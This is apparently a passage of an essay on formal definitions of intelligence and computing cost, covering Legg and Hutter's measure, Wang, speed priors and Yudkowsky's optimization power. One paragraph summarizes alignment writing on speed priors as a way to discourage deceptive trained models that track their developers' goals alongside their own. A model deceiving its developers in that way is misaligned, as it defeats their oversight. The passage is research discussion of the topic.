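They make a similar objection to a definition by W. D. Smith, who allows only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). If a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems as well, they say, those agents would surely be more intelligent. This objection applies to Smith's test, which gives no credit for harder problems, but not to a definition that accepts every problem and penalizes agents for the computing steps they use.

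Legg and Hutter call it a key goal of AI research to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computing, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence. They presumably mean efficiency among capable agents, since the fixed-response agent in the worked example scores 0.30 with a single step per decision but is not the kind of agent AI research aims to build. A year later, Eliezer Yudkowsky instead put the division by resources into the definition of intelligence.

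Legg has also left computing cost out of a more recent definition. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Marcus quotes a social media post in which Legg defines artificial general intelligence as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This is consistent with the 2007 position, although Legg doesn't repeat the argument for it in the post.

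### Few data, many steps

$\Upsilon$ ignores how many computing steps an agent takes within a cycle, but an agent that needs more cycles to learn scores lower. In the version of the biased coin game that offers 1% of the remaining reward each round, an agent that takes ten rounds to find the best guess has a value of 0.75, while one that takes 100 rounds has a value of 0.41. The measure therefore rewards fast learners, which Legg and Hutter suggest we could call "data efficient".

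Elsewhere in the paper, Legg and Hutter remark that trying a vast number of solutions might eventually solve a hard problem without much intelligence. They conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as the problem allows. But their measure penalizes trial and error only when the agent does it in the environment.

Suppose an environment presents an agent with the number 8,633, the product of two primes, and rewards it for naming the smaller one. The agent can make one guess per cycle. A correct guess in cycle $k$ earns $2^{-k}$ and ends the game. Two agents both understand the task. The first guesses the primes in order and reaches the answer, 89, in cycle 24, when the reward is 0.00000006. The second divides 8,633 by the same primes before its first guess, finds 89 and earns 1/2 in the first cycle.

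Both agents have tried 24 candidates. If the number were the product of two 300-digit primes, the second agent would need more than $10^{296}$ divisions but would still earn 1/2.

### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. The machine looks up every reply in a very large table. Block argued that such a machine would have no real intelligence, so passing the test isn't enough to show intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to their measure and to any other test of outward behaviour.

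Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers. An agent with a high $\Upsilon$ works well in a wide range of environments, and this is what matters to them in practice. David Dowe had proposed that a machine should also need a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out the table. Legg and Hutter mention his proposal but place no limits on how an agent works internally.

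A table for the coin game would be large but quick to use. The next guess depends on the earlier results, and each round has three possible results, so a table for the first 40 guesses has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. A table for 110 guesses would have more entries than the Earth has atoms. But to find its 40th guess, the player only has to follow 39 branches, one for each earlier result. If following a branch takes one step, this is about four times as many steps as the program with the counters needs.

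A penalty on steps alone would therefore be light for the table. The table mainly requires memory and the work of filling in its entries, which someone did before the agent started. A definition meant to exclude the table has to count memory, that earlier work, or both.

If physical limits are unavoidable, though, nobody will ever build such a table for a wide range of environments, so accepting it has few practical consequences. Ignoring computing cost matters more when one ordinary program needs 1,000 times as much computation as another, because both programs can exist.

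### Wang's opposite definition

Wang has defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources since the 1990s. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, explains what this requires of a system:

- The system is finite, so its speed and memory are roughly constant over any period, and it has to manage them itself.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer usually loses value the longer it takes.
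- It is open to tasks with any content, including tasks that it has no method for.

"Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited". A pocket calculator has very limited resources, but they are sufficient because it accepts only sums that it can finish. Wang regards running a known algorithm with enough time to complete it as computation rather than intelligence, however much of it a system does. He thinks this explains why people stop regarding a problem as AI once a computer can solve it.

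Wang uses "adaptation" to mean the attempt to use past experience, whether or not it succeeds. If the future differs from the past, an adjustment can make things worse and still count as adaptive. His definition therefore concerns how a system works more than how well it performs. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

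Wang's definition has no formula, so it can't give the three example agents new scores. But it probably excludes the fixed-response agent, which never adapts, and the exhaustive agent, which has enough computing power to examine every continuation. That leaves the learning agent, which ranks second under $\Upsilon$.

Wang replies to Legg and Hutter that, as far as he knows, every test of intelligence has an explicit or implicit time limit. He adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. He says their definition differs from his and many others, but doesn't claim it is wrong, and he thinks the two approaches address different problems.

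The first of these points is fairly weak, because an examiner needs a time limit for practical reasons even if the test isn't meant to measure speed. Psychologists have also disagreed about speed. Francis Galton's early tests included reaction times, while Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, preferred complex mental tasks. The point about exhaustive search is harder to dismiss, because Legg and Hutter themselves mention trying vast numbers of solutions.

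In his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang also objects to AIXI as an idealization. He says that every theory leaves out details, but a theory that leaves out a defining feature of its subject is no longer very relevant to it. He denies that a limited system necessarily becomes more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources.

Alexander defends other infinities in the Legg–Hutter model, such as agents that act forever, by comparing them to the unlimited tape of a Turing machine. No real computer has such a tape, but assuming one makes the theory much simpler. The comparison is reassuring only if results from the unlimited case carry over to real machines. For Turing machines they often do, because a program that uses a megabyte of tape works the same way on any computer with enough memory.

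AIXI's case is less favourable, because AIXItl has to share its steps among so many programs that an ordinary program on the same machine could easily do better. AIXItl may still approach AIXI as its limits grow, but we can't infer much from this about which program is best on a machine someone could build. On that narrower question, Wang's objection seems right.

### Agents with different limits

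Legg and Hutter's first argument is convincing if a definition only has to separate intelligent things from everything else. Every real agent has limited computing resources, so requiring such limits in the definition would not exclude any of them. The limits also affect $\Upsilon$ indirectly. For example, a chess program that has to stop searching sooner plays worse and earns less reward.

But agents have different limits, and $\Upsilon$ is supposed to compare them. Suppose a program P searches for one second before each action. It scores 0.70 on a laptop and 0.80 on a cluster 1,000 times as fast. Another program, Q, scores 0.75 on the laptop. $\Upsilon$ ranks the cluster running P first, which is useful to someone who wants the most capable system. Someone who wants the better program also needs to know how much computing each system used, and they can't work that out from the fact that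 all computers are finite.

Legg and Hutter could reply that the buyer wants to know about efficiency, which they never called unimportant. The disagreement is then partly about which quantity to call intelligence. Their first case shows that a definition need not include a general statement that agents have limits, but comparing agents may still require knowing how much computing each one uses.

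Their second case affects fewer definitions than it seems to. Its main target appears to be Wang, who makes insufficient resources a condition of intelligence. But he applies the condition to a system's overall situation and allows that some of its tasks may be easy. A vastly more powerful computer could still be intelligent by his definition, because it would be finite and people could give it tasks that were too hard for it. The condition excludes only machines with enough resources for everything that anyone might ask of them, such as AIXI, which has unlimited computing.

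A definition that divides performance by the resources used doesn't rule out powerful machines either, but a machine's score depends on which resource is counted. Suppose a new computer performs $10^{30}$ steps with the energy that one step takes today, and uses all of them on each decision. Its reward per step will be very low, but its reward per unit of energy may be very high.

The rat is a better argument against dividing ability by resources. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and a rat's about 2 grams, so a rat with human abilities would have 700 times as much ability per gram as a human. Even a rat with 1% of human ability would have seven times as much per gram, but hardly anyone uses the word "intelligent" to mean ability per gram.

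However, the example is about brain size, not time. If one person solves in a minute the puzzles that take another a year, most people would call the first more intelligent, even if both eventually solve them all. Ordinary usage seems to take some resources into account but not others, so it doesn't settle whether a definition of intelligence should include computing cost.

### Computing inside the agent, money outside it

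Computing is only one of the resources that help agents achieve their goals. A forum post, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, points out that a billion dollars would vastly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's informal definition would count this as a gain in intelligence, but nobody would say that the money itself had made the person more intelligent.

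The formula avoids the problem because, as a commenter replied to the post, money is part of the state of the world and so belongs to the environment. Every agent starts a given environment with the same amount of money and brings only its way of choosing actions. The commenter treats physical strength the same way, but notes that a program could come with built-in social skills.

This does not justify leaving out the cost of computing. $\Upsilon$ excludes both the benefits and the cost of an agent's private wealth, but it excludes only the cost of computing. A faster processor lets an agent search further before each action, and any extra reward this earns raises the agent's score.

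This makes the boundary between agent and environment important. Suppose an agent in the factoring game can't divide, but the environment contains a calculator that does one division per cycle. The agent needs 24 cycles to find 89 and gives its answer in cycle 25, for a reward of 0.00000003. If the same calculator is part of the agent, the agent earns 1/2.

The post's author objects that in humans, strength and intelligence both depend on the body, so it isn't obvious that strength belongs to the environment and intelligence to the agent. The commenter agrees that the boundary is less clear when an agent is part of the world it acts in. A program that can rent more processors while it runs is such an agent, because it pays for them with money from the environment and uses them to choose its actions.

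## 2007–2016: Giving slow environments less weight

Legg and Hutter left the agent's computing out of their measure, but they suggested taking the environment's computing into account. A practical test based on $\Upsilon$ needs a replacement for the incomputable $K$ in its weights, and *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) calls finding one the key challenge. Legg and Hutter propose two, Levin complexity $Kt$ and Schmidhuber's speed prior. Both are computable, and both give an environment less weight if it takes many steps to run. Legg and Hutter also find this intuitive, because people wouldn't usually call a very short program simple if it ran for an enormous time.

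Neither replacement charges the agent for its own steps. In the worked example, the exhaustive agent therefore stays in first place.

### The C-Test

A test based on $Kt$ already existed. The C-Test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo introduced in 1998, consists of letter puzzles like those in IQ tests, and it rates each puzzle by its $Kt$. One of them asks for the next letter in

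a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _

The missing letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ is g, because two sequences alternate. One runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other skips every second letter (a, c, e, g). The puzzle has a complexity of 12, compared with 9 for a, d, g, j, _.

Many rules fit any short sequence, so each puzzle must have one rule that is much simpler than the others. This requirement also makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter describe the results with human subjects as intuitively reasonable, and in 2007 they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had led to a usable test.

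The C-Test is only a partial precedent, because it uses $Kt$ to measure how hard a question is, whereas weights of $2^{-Kt}$ would make environments with a high $Kt$ count for less. The test shows that $Kt$ can work as a practical measure of complexity for short sequences, but it doesn't show that $2^{-Kt}$ is the right weight. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the test is that the person taking it only observes a sequence and never acts.

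When an environment responds to actions, its running time can depend on them. Schaul and colleagues propose a version of $Kt$ that uses the environment's expected running time, and they consider only environments that end after finitely many interactions. They mention a physical simulation that takes longer to compute when the agent jumps into a liquid than when it stands still. Suppose the simulation takes 1,024 times as many steps after a jump. If each agent's own behaviour determined the running time, the environment would get 1,024 times as much weight for an agent that never jumps as for one that always does, so the two agents would be taking different tests. A designer can avoid this by using the same running time for every agent, such as the longest one allowed.

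### The speed prior

Solomonoff's distribution does not depend on how long programs run. Schmidhuber (2002) argues that the distribution assumes too little about where data come from, and that predictions become feasible only if we also assume limits on the computing that produced the data.

Schmidhuber had introduced such a distribution two years earlier, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. The paper starts from a procedure called FAST, which runs through the same phases as universal search but prints whatever the programs output, without checking whether it solves a problem. FAST eventually prints the beginning of every computable sequence, taking only a constant factor longer than the fastest program for that sequence.

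Each phase takes about twice as much computing as the one before, so Schmidhuber makes it half as likely. The speed prior of a string $x$ is

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-l(p)}$$

where the inner sum covers the programs whose output in phase $i$ begins with $x$.

Schmidhuber also describes a random process that produces strings with these probabilities. The process tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes $i$ tosses, the machine may run for $2^i$ steps. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, the process tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the time limit.

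A longer program is therefore at a double disadvantage. Each extra bit has to come up correctly in a coin toss, and it also halves the time available. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program of $l$ bits that takes $t$ steps contributes $2^{-2l}/t$ to Schmidhuber's prior, up to a constant factor. They propose a second speed prior that counts the length only once:

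$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-l(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Since $2^{-l}/t$ equals $2^{-(l + \log_2 t)}$, this version applies the sum from the definition of $Kt$ directly to each program.

The two versions can differ in which of two programs they give more weight. Suppose the 3-bit program that needs 100 steps and the 8-bit program that needs 2, from the universal search example, print the same string. Solomonoff's distribution gives the 3-bit program 32 times the weight of the 8-bit one, and Schmidhuber's prior gives it 16 times the weight. In $S_{Kt}$ the weights are 1/800 and 1/512, so the 8-bit program has about 1.6 times the weight of the 3-bit one.

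### Schmidhuber's reason for the penalty

Schmidhuber wanted a theory of which universe we are likely to live in. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes, perhaps as a by-product of searching for something else. If the programmer's resources are limited, the sensible method is FAST, which produces each universe about as quickly as possible. FAST runs in phases, and we can't tell which one is running now, but Schmidhuber assumes that the programmer is less likely to run a phase the more computation it needs. He postulates that the total probability of all histories that take FAST more than $t$ steps is inversely proportional to $t$. He prefers this to a fixed cut-off, such as allowing only histories that a program can compute in polynomial time, because he sees no natural justification for a cut-off.

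Some unusual predictions follow. The chance that the universe will last $2^n$ times as long as it has so far is at most $2^{-n}$, unless its early history was much harder to compute than what comes later. Events that physicists regard as random, such as the timing of a neutron's decay, would have to come from a short, fast program whose output only looks random. Schmidhuber acknowledges that this contradicts mainstream physics, and he encourages physicists to look for patterns in decay data. He also concedes that there is no known limit on how long it might take to find such a program, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

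Even readers who accept the Great Programmer have little reason to accept the exact rate, which comes from the postulate. A limited programmer makes slow universes less likely, but their probability could fall inversely with $t^2$ or $\sqrt{t}$ just as well as with $t$.

Legg and Hutter's proposal doesn't depend on this story, because a test designer can choose weights for purely practical reasons. But if the weights are chosen that way, the story doesn't support them, and a fast environment isn't obviously a better test of intelligence than a slow one whose program is the same length.

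### Environments that respond to actions

Daniel Filan extended $S_{Kt}$ to interactive environments in 2015. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents it, the prior probability of receiving the observations and rewards $e$ in response to the actions $a$ is

$$S_{Kt}(e \parallel a) = \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-l(p)}}{t(p, a, e)}$$

The sum covers all environment programs $p$ that respond to $a$ with $e$, and $t(p,a,e)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to do so. Without the division by $t$, the formula is AIXI's mixture. It includes the agent's actions but not the number of steps the agent took to choose them.

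The penalty can grow during the agent's life, because $t$ counts all steps since the beginning. Suppose two environment programs have the same length and have matched everything observed so far. One takes 10 steps per cycle. The other recomputes the whole history each cycle, so it takes 10 steps in the first cycle, 20 in the second and so on. After one cycle they have equal weight. After 1,000 cycles the first has taken 10,000 steps and the second about 5 million, so the first has about 500 times the weight of the second.

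An agent with this prior can learn the value of its own policy if it looks ahead only a bounded number of cycles and the environment's probabilities are "estimable in polynomial time", which means that a program can calculate them to within a constant factor in polynomial time. The gap between the reward the agent expects from its policy and the policy's true value then shrinks to zero on average over the agent's lifetime. AIXI's mixture has a stronger guarantee, because the gap itself, and not only its average, goes to zero in every computable environment, however far the agent looks ahead.

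Neither guarantee covers actions the agent doesn't take, so the agent can still stop exploring too soon, as AIXI can.

### What speed priors can learn to predict

Filan and colleagues were the first to prove how well a speed-prior predictor performs on data that don't come from a similar prior. The predictor receives a sequence one bit at a time and predicts whichever next bit is more likely under the prior.

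Suppose the sequence is deterministic. Each time the predictor guesses wrong, the bit that actually came had at most half of the remaining probability, so after $m$ wrong guesses the prior probability of the whole sequence so far is at most $2^{-m}$. That probability is also at least $2^{-l}/t$, because a program that prints the sequence contributes that much to $S_{Kt}$. So $m$ is at most $l + \log_2 t$.

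Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first $n$ bits in $n^2$ steps. The predictor then makes at most 120 mistakes over the first thousand bits and at most 140 over the first million. With Schmidhuber's prior, which counts the program's length twice, the limit over a million bits is 240. With Solomonoff's distribution, which has no time penalty, it is 100, so taking time into account raises the predictor's limit by 40 mistakes.

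The difference between the speed priors matters more when the sequence involves chance. If $L$ is the expected number of mistakes that someone who knows the true probabilities would make, Filan and colleagues show that a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ makes at most

$$2D + 2\sqrt{L \cdot D}$$

more on average, where $D$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length. This holds for all probabilities estimable in polynomial time. For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing heads leads to about 100,000 mistakes. If $D$ were 20, the predictor would make at most about 2,900 more.

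The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior. A program that prints a particular series of coin tosses must contain the results in some form, and the prior penalizes each of these bits twice. The proof then allows $D$ to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, which makes the limit on mistakes uninformative. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has no comparable guarantee for sequences that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

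They also compare $S_{Kt}$ with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but its user has to set limits on the complexity and running time of the source in advance. If the limit on running time is $n^3$ and the true source needs $n^4$ steps, the guarantee doesn't apply. $S_{Kt}$ doesn't require these limits but takes far more computing.

### How long speed priors take to compute

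Filan and colleagues approximate both priors by running FAST for $k$ phases and adding up the contributions found so far. The missing contributions total at most $2^{-k}$ for Schmidhuber's prior but can total as much as $2/(k+1)$ for $S_{Kt}$, because there are many long programs and their length counts against them only once.

Approximating Schmidhuber's prior with a guaranteed error of at most 0.001 takes 10 phases, or about 18,000 steps by their count. The same guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ takes 1,999 phases and more than $10^{605}$ steps. Long strings have tiny probabilities, so a useful approximation has to be much more accurate than this.

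The table compares both priors with Solomonoff's distribution. The running times are upper limits for a string of $n$ bits.

| | Solomonoff | Schmidhuber | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns fast sequences without chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns fast sequences with chance | Yes | Open | Yes |
| Time to approximate | Incomputable | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time to approximate on fast sequences | Incomputable | Polynomial | Exponential |

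A sequence is "fast" here if it can be computed in polynomial time or, when it involves chance, if its probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time. The last row applies to fast sequences without chance. Counting length twice means Schmidhuber's prior takes less computation, since long programs soon stop mattering, but the proof for sequences with chance no longer works.

No program can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all strings. If one could, we could generate a sequence by repeatedly using the program to find the more likely next bit and writing down the other one. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so a predictor using the program should make only a few mistakes on it. Yet the predictor would get every bit wrong. Filan and colleagues remark that both priors, like Solomonoff's distribution, can predict every sequence in a certain class and therefore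 cannot belong to that class.

In 2016, Filan and colleagues left open whether their limits on mistakes could be improved and where the true running times lie between the lower and upper limits. They also suggested a more general prior that mixes probability distributions directly and penalizes each for its computing time, but they couldn't say how hard it would be to compute.

### Later work

In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) looked for faster ways to compute a speed prior on a quantum computer. Their first algorithm gives a quadratic speed-up, which would reduce $2^{100}$ steps to about $2^{50}$. Their second is exponentially faster than the ordinary method but gives a cruder approximation. The main obstacle is that the probabilities are often so small that the error exceeds the result unless the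 computer repeats the calculation many times. They hope to use such algorithms in AIXIq, their approximation of AIXI.

Researchers in AI alignment use the term "speed prior" differently, to mean a preference for trained models that do little computing. *Musings on the Speed Prior* applies it to a class of priors that combine the size and depth of a circuit or the length and running time of a program. One hope is that such a preference could discourage deception. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* presents an argument that a deceptive model has to track its developers' intended goal as well as its own, and that a strong penalty on computing might prevent this extra work. The post also gives the rebuttal that, for large models with varied tasks, a preference for speed may still favour models that contain a learning process of their own, as a preference for simplicity does.

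This kind of penalty applies to the model that makes the decisions, whereas Legg and Hutter proposed penalizing the environment.

### The three agents with time-penalized weights

To re-score the worked example, suppose that the shortest programs for environments A, B and C take 1, 2 and 1,024 steps to run, and that longer programs for the same environments aren't fast enough to give a lower $Kt$.

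| Environment | $K$ | Steps | $Kt$ | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| C | 3 | 1,024 | 13 | 1/8 | 1/8,192 |

The agents earn the same rewards in each environment as before, so only the weights change. For the learning agent, the new score is $0.9/2 + 0.8/8 + 0.4/8{,}192$, or about 0.550.

| Agent | Steps per decision | Score with $2^{-K}$ | Score with $2^{-Kt}$ |
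|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 1,000,000 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Learning | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.550 |
| Fixed-response | 1 | 0.30 | 0.275 |

**The exhaustive agent still scores highest, because the measure penalizes the environment's computing and not the agent's.** It would score 0.625 even if it needed a trillion steps per decision instead of a million. Changing the running times of A, B and C could not put another agent ahead, since the exhaustive agent earns the most in all three.

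The exhaustive agent's lead over the learning agent shrinks from 25% to 14% because C, the environment where the learning agent does worst, happens to be slow and loses almost all of its weight. The number of steps the exhaustive agent takes has no effect on the lead. If A took 1,024 steps and C took one, the exhaustive agent would score 0.250 and the learning agent 0.150, a lead of 67%.

A fast environment can still require a lot of computing from the agent, so penalizing slow environments does not indirectly penalize the agent's computing. In the factoring game, the environment only has to multiply two primes and compare each guess with the smaller one, which is quick even when trial division would take the agent an astronomical number of steps.

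The new weights make the measure easier to use because they are computable and limit the average computation needed to run the test. Suppose a tester draws environments at random, using their weights as probabilities. Running the environment takes an average of 129 steps per draw with the old weights, nearly all of them from C, and 0.875 steps with the new ones, counting draws that select no environment as zero. The average can never exceed one step, even with infinitely many environments, because dividing a program's weight by its running time makes it less likely to be drawn in exact proportion to how long it runs.

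The ideal agent changes too. AIXI's mixture is incomputable, but a program can approximate $S_{Kt}$ as closely as we like. So if the agent plans only a limited number of cycles ahead, a program can find a nearly optimal action under this prior. No program can reliably do this for AIXI. The new agent would still be far too slow to use with the known methods for computing $S_{Kt}$, and its slowness wouldn't lower its score on the measure.

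Scores still depend on the reference machine. Environment D from the earlier example rewards only the first action that the fixed-response agent always takes. D needs hardly any computing, so a time penalty doesn't stop someone from designing a machine that runs it with a one-bit program. If D takes one step and the programs for A, B and C each become one bit longer, the fixed-response agent scores 0.64, the exhaustive agent 0.31 and the learning agent 0.28.

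Running times also depend on the choice of machine, because one machine may be slow at simulating another. Legg and Hutter note that $Kt$ is stable across machines only if they can simulate each other in linear time. If simulation squares the number of steps, C needs about a million steps instead of 1,024, and its weight falls by another factor of 1,024.

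## 2008: Yudkowsky's optimization power divided by resources

A time penalty on environments does not count the agent's own computation. In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a definition that does. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means reaching outcomes the agent prefers, in many domains, using few resources. He developed the idea in blog posts on three consecutive days.

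### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, begins with how small a target an agent has hit. His method requires a ranking of all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, and a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, we can simply count them. The optimization power of reaching an outcome $x$ is then

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

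*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. A share of one in a million gives about 20 bits. Without the logarithm, the numbers would soon become unmanageable. For example, producing a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly rearranging a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries.

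A random choice scores $n$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-n}$, so a high score is evidence that something was steering towards the outcome. The strength of this evidence depends on how well we know the agent's preferences. After any 30 coin tosses, we could suppose a mind that wanted exactly that series and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a goal has to shorten our description of what happens. Describing this goal takes as many bits as writing down the tosses, so assuming a mind gains us nothing.

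When outcomes vary continuously, we can't count them, and the score depends on how we measure them. Suppose an agent can cut a square with sides of up to a metre, prefers larger squares, and cuts one with 90 cm sides. If all side lengths are equally likely, 10% of squares are at least as large and the agent scores 3.3 bits. If all areas are equally likely, the share is 19% and the score is 2.4 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead assumes a default distribution over outcomes, which can describe what we would expect if the agent did nothing.

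Bits measure how rare good solutions are, which can be very different from how hard they are to find. A commenter named Toby compared outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that form a nice-sounding song. Only two strings solve the first task, so solving it is worth 9,999,999 bits. The song task has many more solutions, so it is worth fewer bits, though it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people instantly think of a short program for it, and that it would be the harder one for someone who could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed. That is true, but an intelligent agent is one that doesn't have to search that way.

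### Dividing by resources

Another commenter complained that the measure ignores the number of trials, so an agent that finds a solution on the first attempt scores no higher than one that finds it after a billion.

Yudkowsky addressed this the next day, in the post that introduced his definition of intelligence. Natural selection has great optimization power and works across many domains, having produced both bees and beavers. But it does so by running millions of real experiments, and he considers it unbelievably stupid by human standards. An AI researcher he mentions suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky counts these as inputs, so he suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used.

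We can apply this to the three agents from the earlier example, using steps as the resource. Their rewards don't convert into bits, because a reward of 0.9 doesn't tell us how many other outcomes would have been as good. Suppose instead that they face a single decision with the following results:

| Agent | Outcome reached | Bits | Steps | Bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Best 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 |
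| Learning | Best 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Fixed-response | Best half | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exhaustive agent reaches by far the best outcome but gets the lowest score. The fixed-response agent gets the highest score, although a random choice would average 1.4 bits of optimization power.

The learning agent's score is 500 times the exhaustive agent's, but this doesn't show that it has a better method. A program that draws one random outcome per step and keeps the best would average about 11 bits after 1,000 steps and 21 after 1,000,000, slightly more than each agent achieves in the same number of steps. Each doubling of the steps adds only one bit, so the same program scores far lower when it runs for longer.

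The number of bits also depends on how long the search runs. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* points out that exhaustive search gets one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. The difference is about 19 bits if the search examines outcomes at a constant rate and hasn't run out of them. The commenter accepts the score for a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, but says it isn't well defined for an algorithm in the abstract. Dividing by the number of steps doesn't help, because someone still has to decide when the search stops.

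As an alternative to dividing, Yudkowsky also suggests asking how much prior optimization it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. By this standard, neither the exhaustive nor the learning agent would be impressive, since a few lines of random search code can match them. A system that only a rare program could match would rank much higher. But *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later reposting, summarizes the idea as dividing by the prior optimization that went into the system.

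The two versions can rank agents in opposite order. Suppose one agent reaches 10 bits and one in $2^{30}$ random programs could match it, while a second reaches 20 bits and one in $2^{80}$ could match it. If prior optimization is the score, the second agent ranks higher, with 80 bits against 30. If prior optimization is the divisor, the first ranks higher, with 10/30 ≈ 0.33 against 20/80 = 0.25. Dividing by prior optimization would penalize Block's look-up table, but Yudkowsky's wording doesn't clearly include that division.

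### Comparison with Υ

| | Υ | Yudkowsky's definition |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | A policy | An outcome, and through it the system that produced it |
| Goal | Reward from the environment | The agent's own preferences |
| Unit | Expected total reward, from 0 to 1 | Bits, or bits per unit of resource |
| Needs weights for | Environments | Outcomes |
| Different domains | One weighted sum | Required, but with no rule for combining them |
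| Agent's computing | Ignored | Counted, but with no list of resources |
| Formula | Complete, incomputable | Only for optimization power |

Yudkowsky wanted to compare agents with different goals, so he measured optimization power in bits, which depend only on how an agent ranks the outcomes. An average of the agents' own utilities would not work, because adding 3 to every utility or multiplying them all by 5 changes the average without changing what the agent wants. The disadvantage of using only the ranking is that the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits and the second best scores 9, whether the difference between them is a cent or a million dollars. Legg and Hutter avoid having to compare different utility scales by giving all agents the same rewards.

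Scoring outcomes also gives credit for luck. If only one lottery ticket in 100 million wins, its buyer achieves about 27 bits. Υ averages over chance, so a lucky result doesn't change an agent's score. When we know the probabilities and the agent's utilities, Yudkowsky suggests a similar correction, measuring how rare it is for a plan to have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. All tickets have the same expected value before the draw, so choosing the winning one earns 0 bits under this measure.

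Yudkowsky uses the word "cross-domain" to exclude specialists like Deep Blue, but his formula has no term for it. Deep Blue only plays chess, whereas a person can watch a bee build a hive and a beaver build a dam, and then design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky accepts that no agent can optimize in every possible universe, and says that humans operate in orderly universes, among processes that aren't too complicated. This resembles Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments, but he gives no weights, so we can't calculate how much success in one domain makes up for failure in another.

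Yudkowsky leaves part of the calculation undefined, whereas Υ is at least fully specified. He regards optimization power as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

### The economic definition

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". He proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how a system's output on a task depends on each of its inputs. It shows, for example, how much output a little more memory or computing time adds.

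Yudkowsky responded in the third post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). He conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving" and gave a counterexample of his own. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score the same number of bits per operation, but he suspected the second was better designed, because its outcome is about a trillion times rarer and took only twice as many operations. Random search would have gained one bit from doubling its operations.

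Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. This is enough to rank human engineers above natural selection, which had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, $10^{44}$ experiments. But the ordering leaves some pairs unranked. The exhaustive agent gets 10 more bits than the learning agent but uses 1,000 times as many steps, so we can't rank them without knowing how each would do with the other's number of steps.

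A production function would supply that information. Suppose program P gets 10 bits from 1,000 steps and 12 bits from a million, while program Q gets 8 bits and 20 bits from the same numbers of steps. P is better at 1,000 steps and Q is better at a million, and no single ratio can express both facts. Yudkowsky asked whether a partial derivative, which divides a little extra output by a little extra input, is less naive than dividing the totals. One clear advantage is that it describes a particular point on the curve, so it doesn't lead us to compare P at 1,000 steps with Q at a million.

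His other doubts about the economic approach are harder to answer:

- Economists can add up different inputs by using market prices, but someone has to set the prices. A society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid prices. And if the question is how smart a whole economy is, we can't take that economy's own prices for granted.
- Production functions work best with interchangeable goods. Computing time is interchangeable, but knowledge isn't, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one.
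- If a mind would rather have two units of processing power than one of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is twice as valuable or the mind is bad at using its processor.

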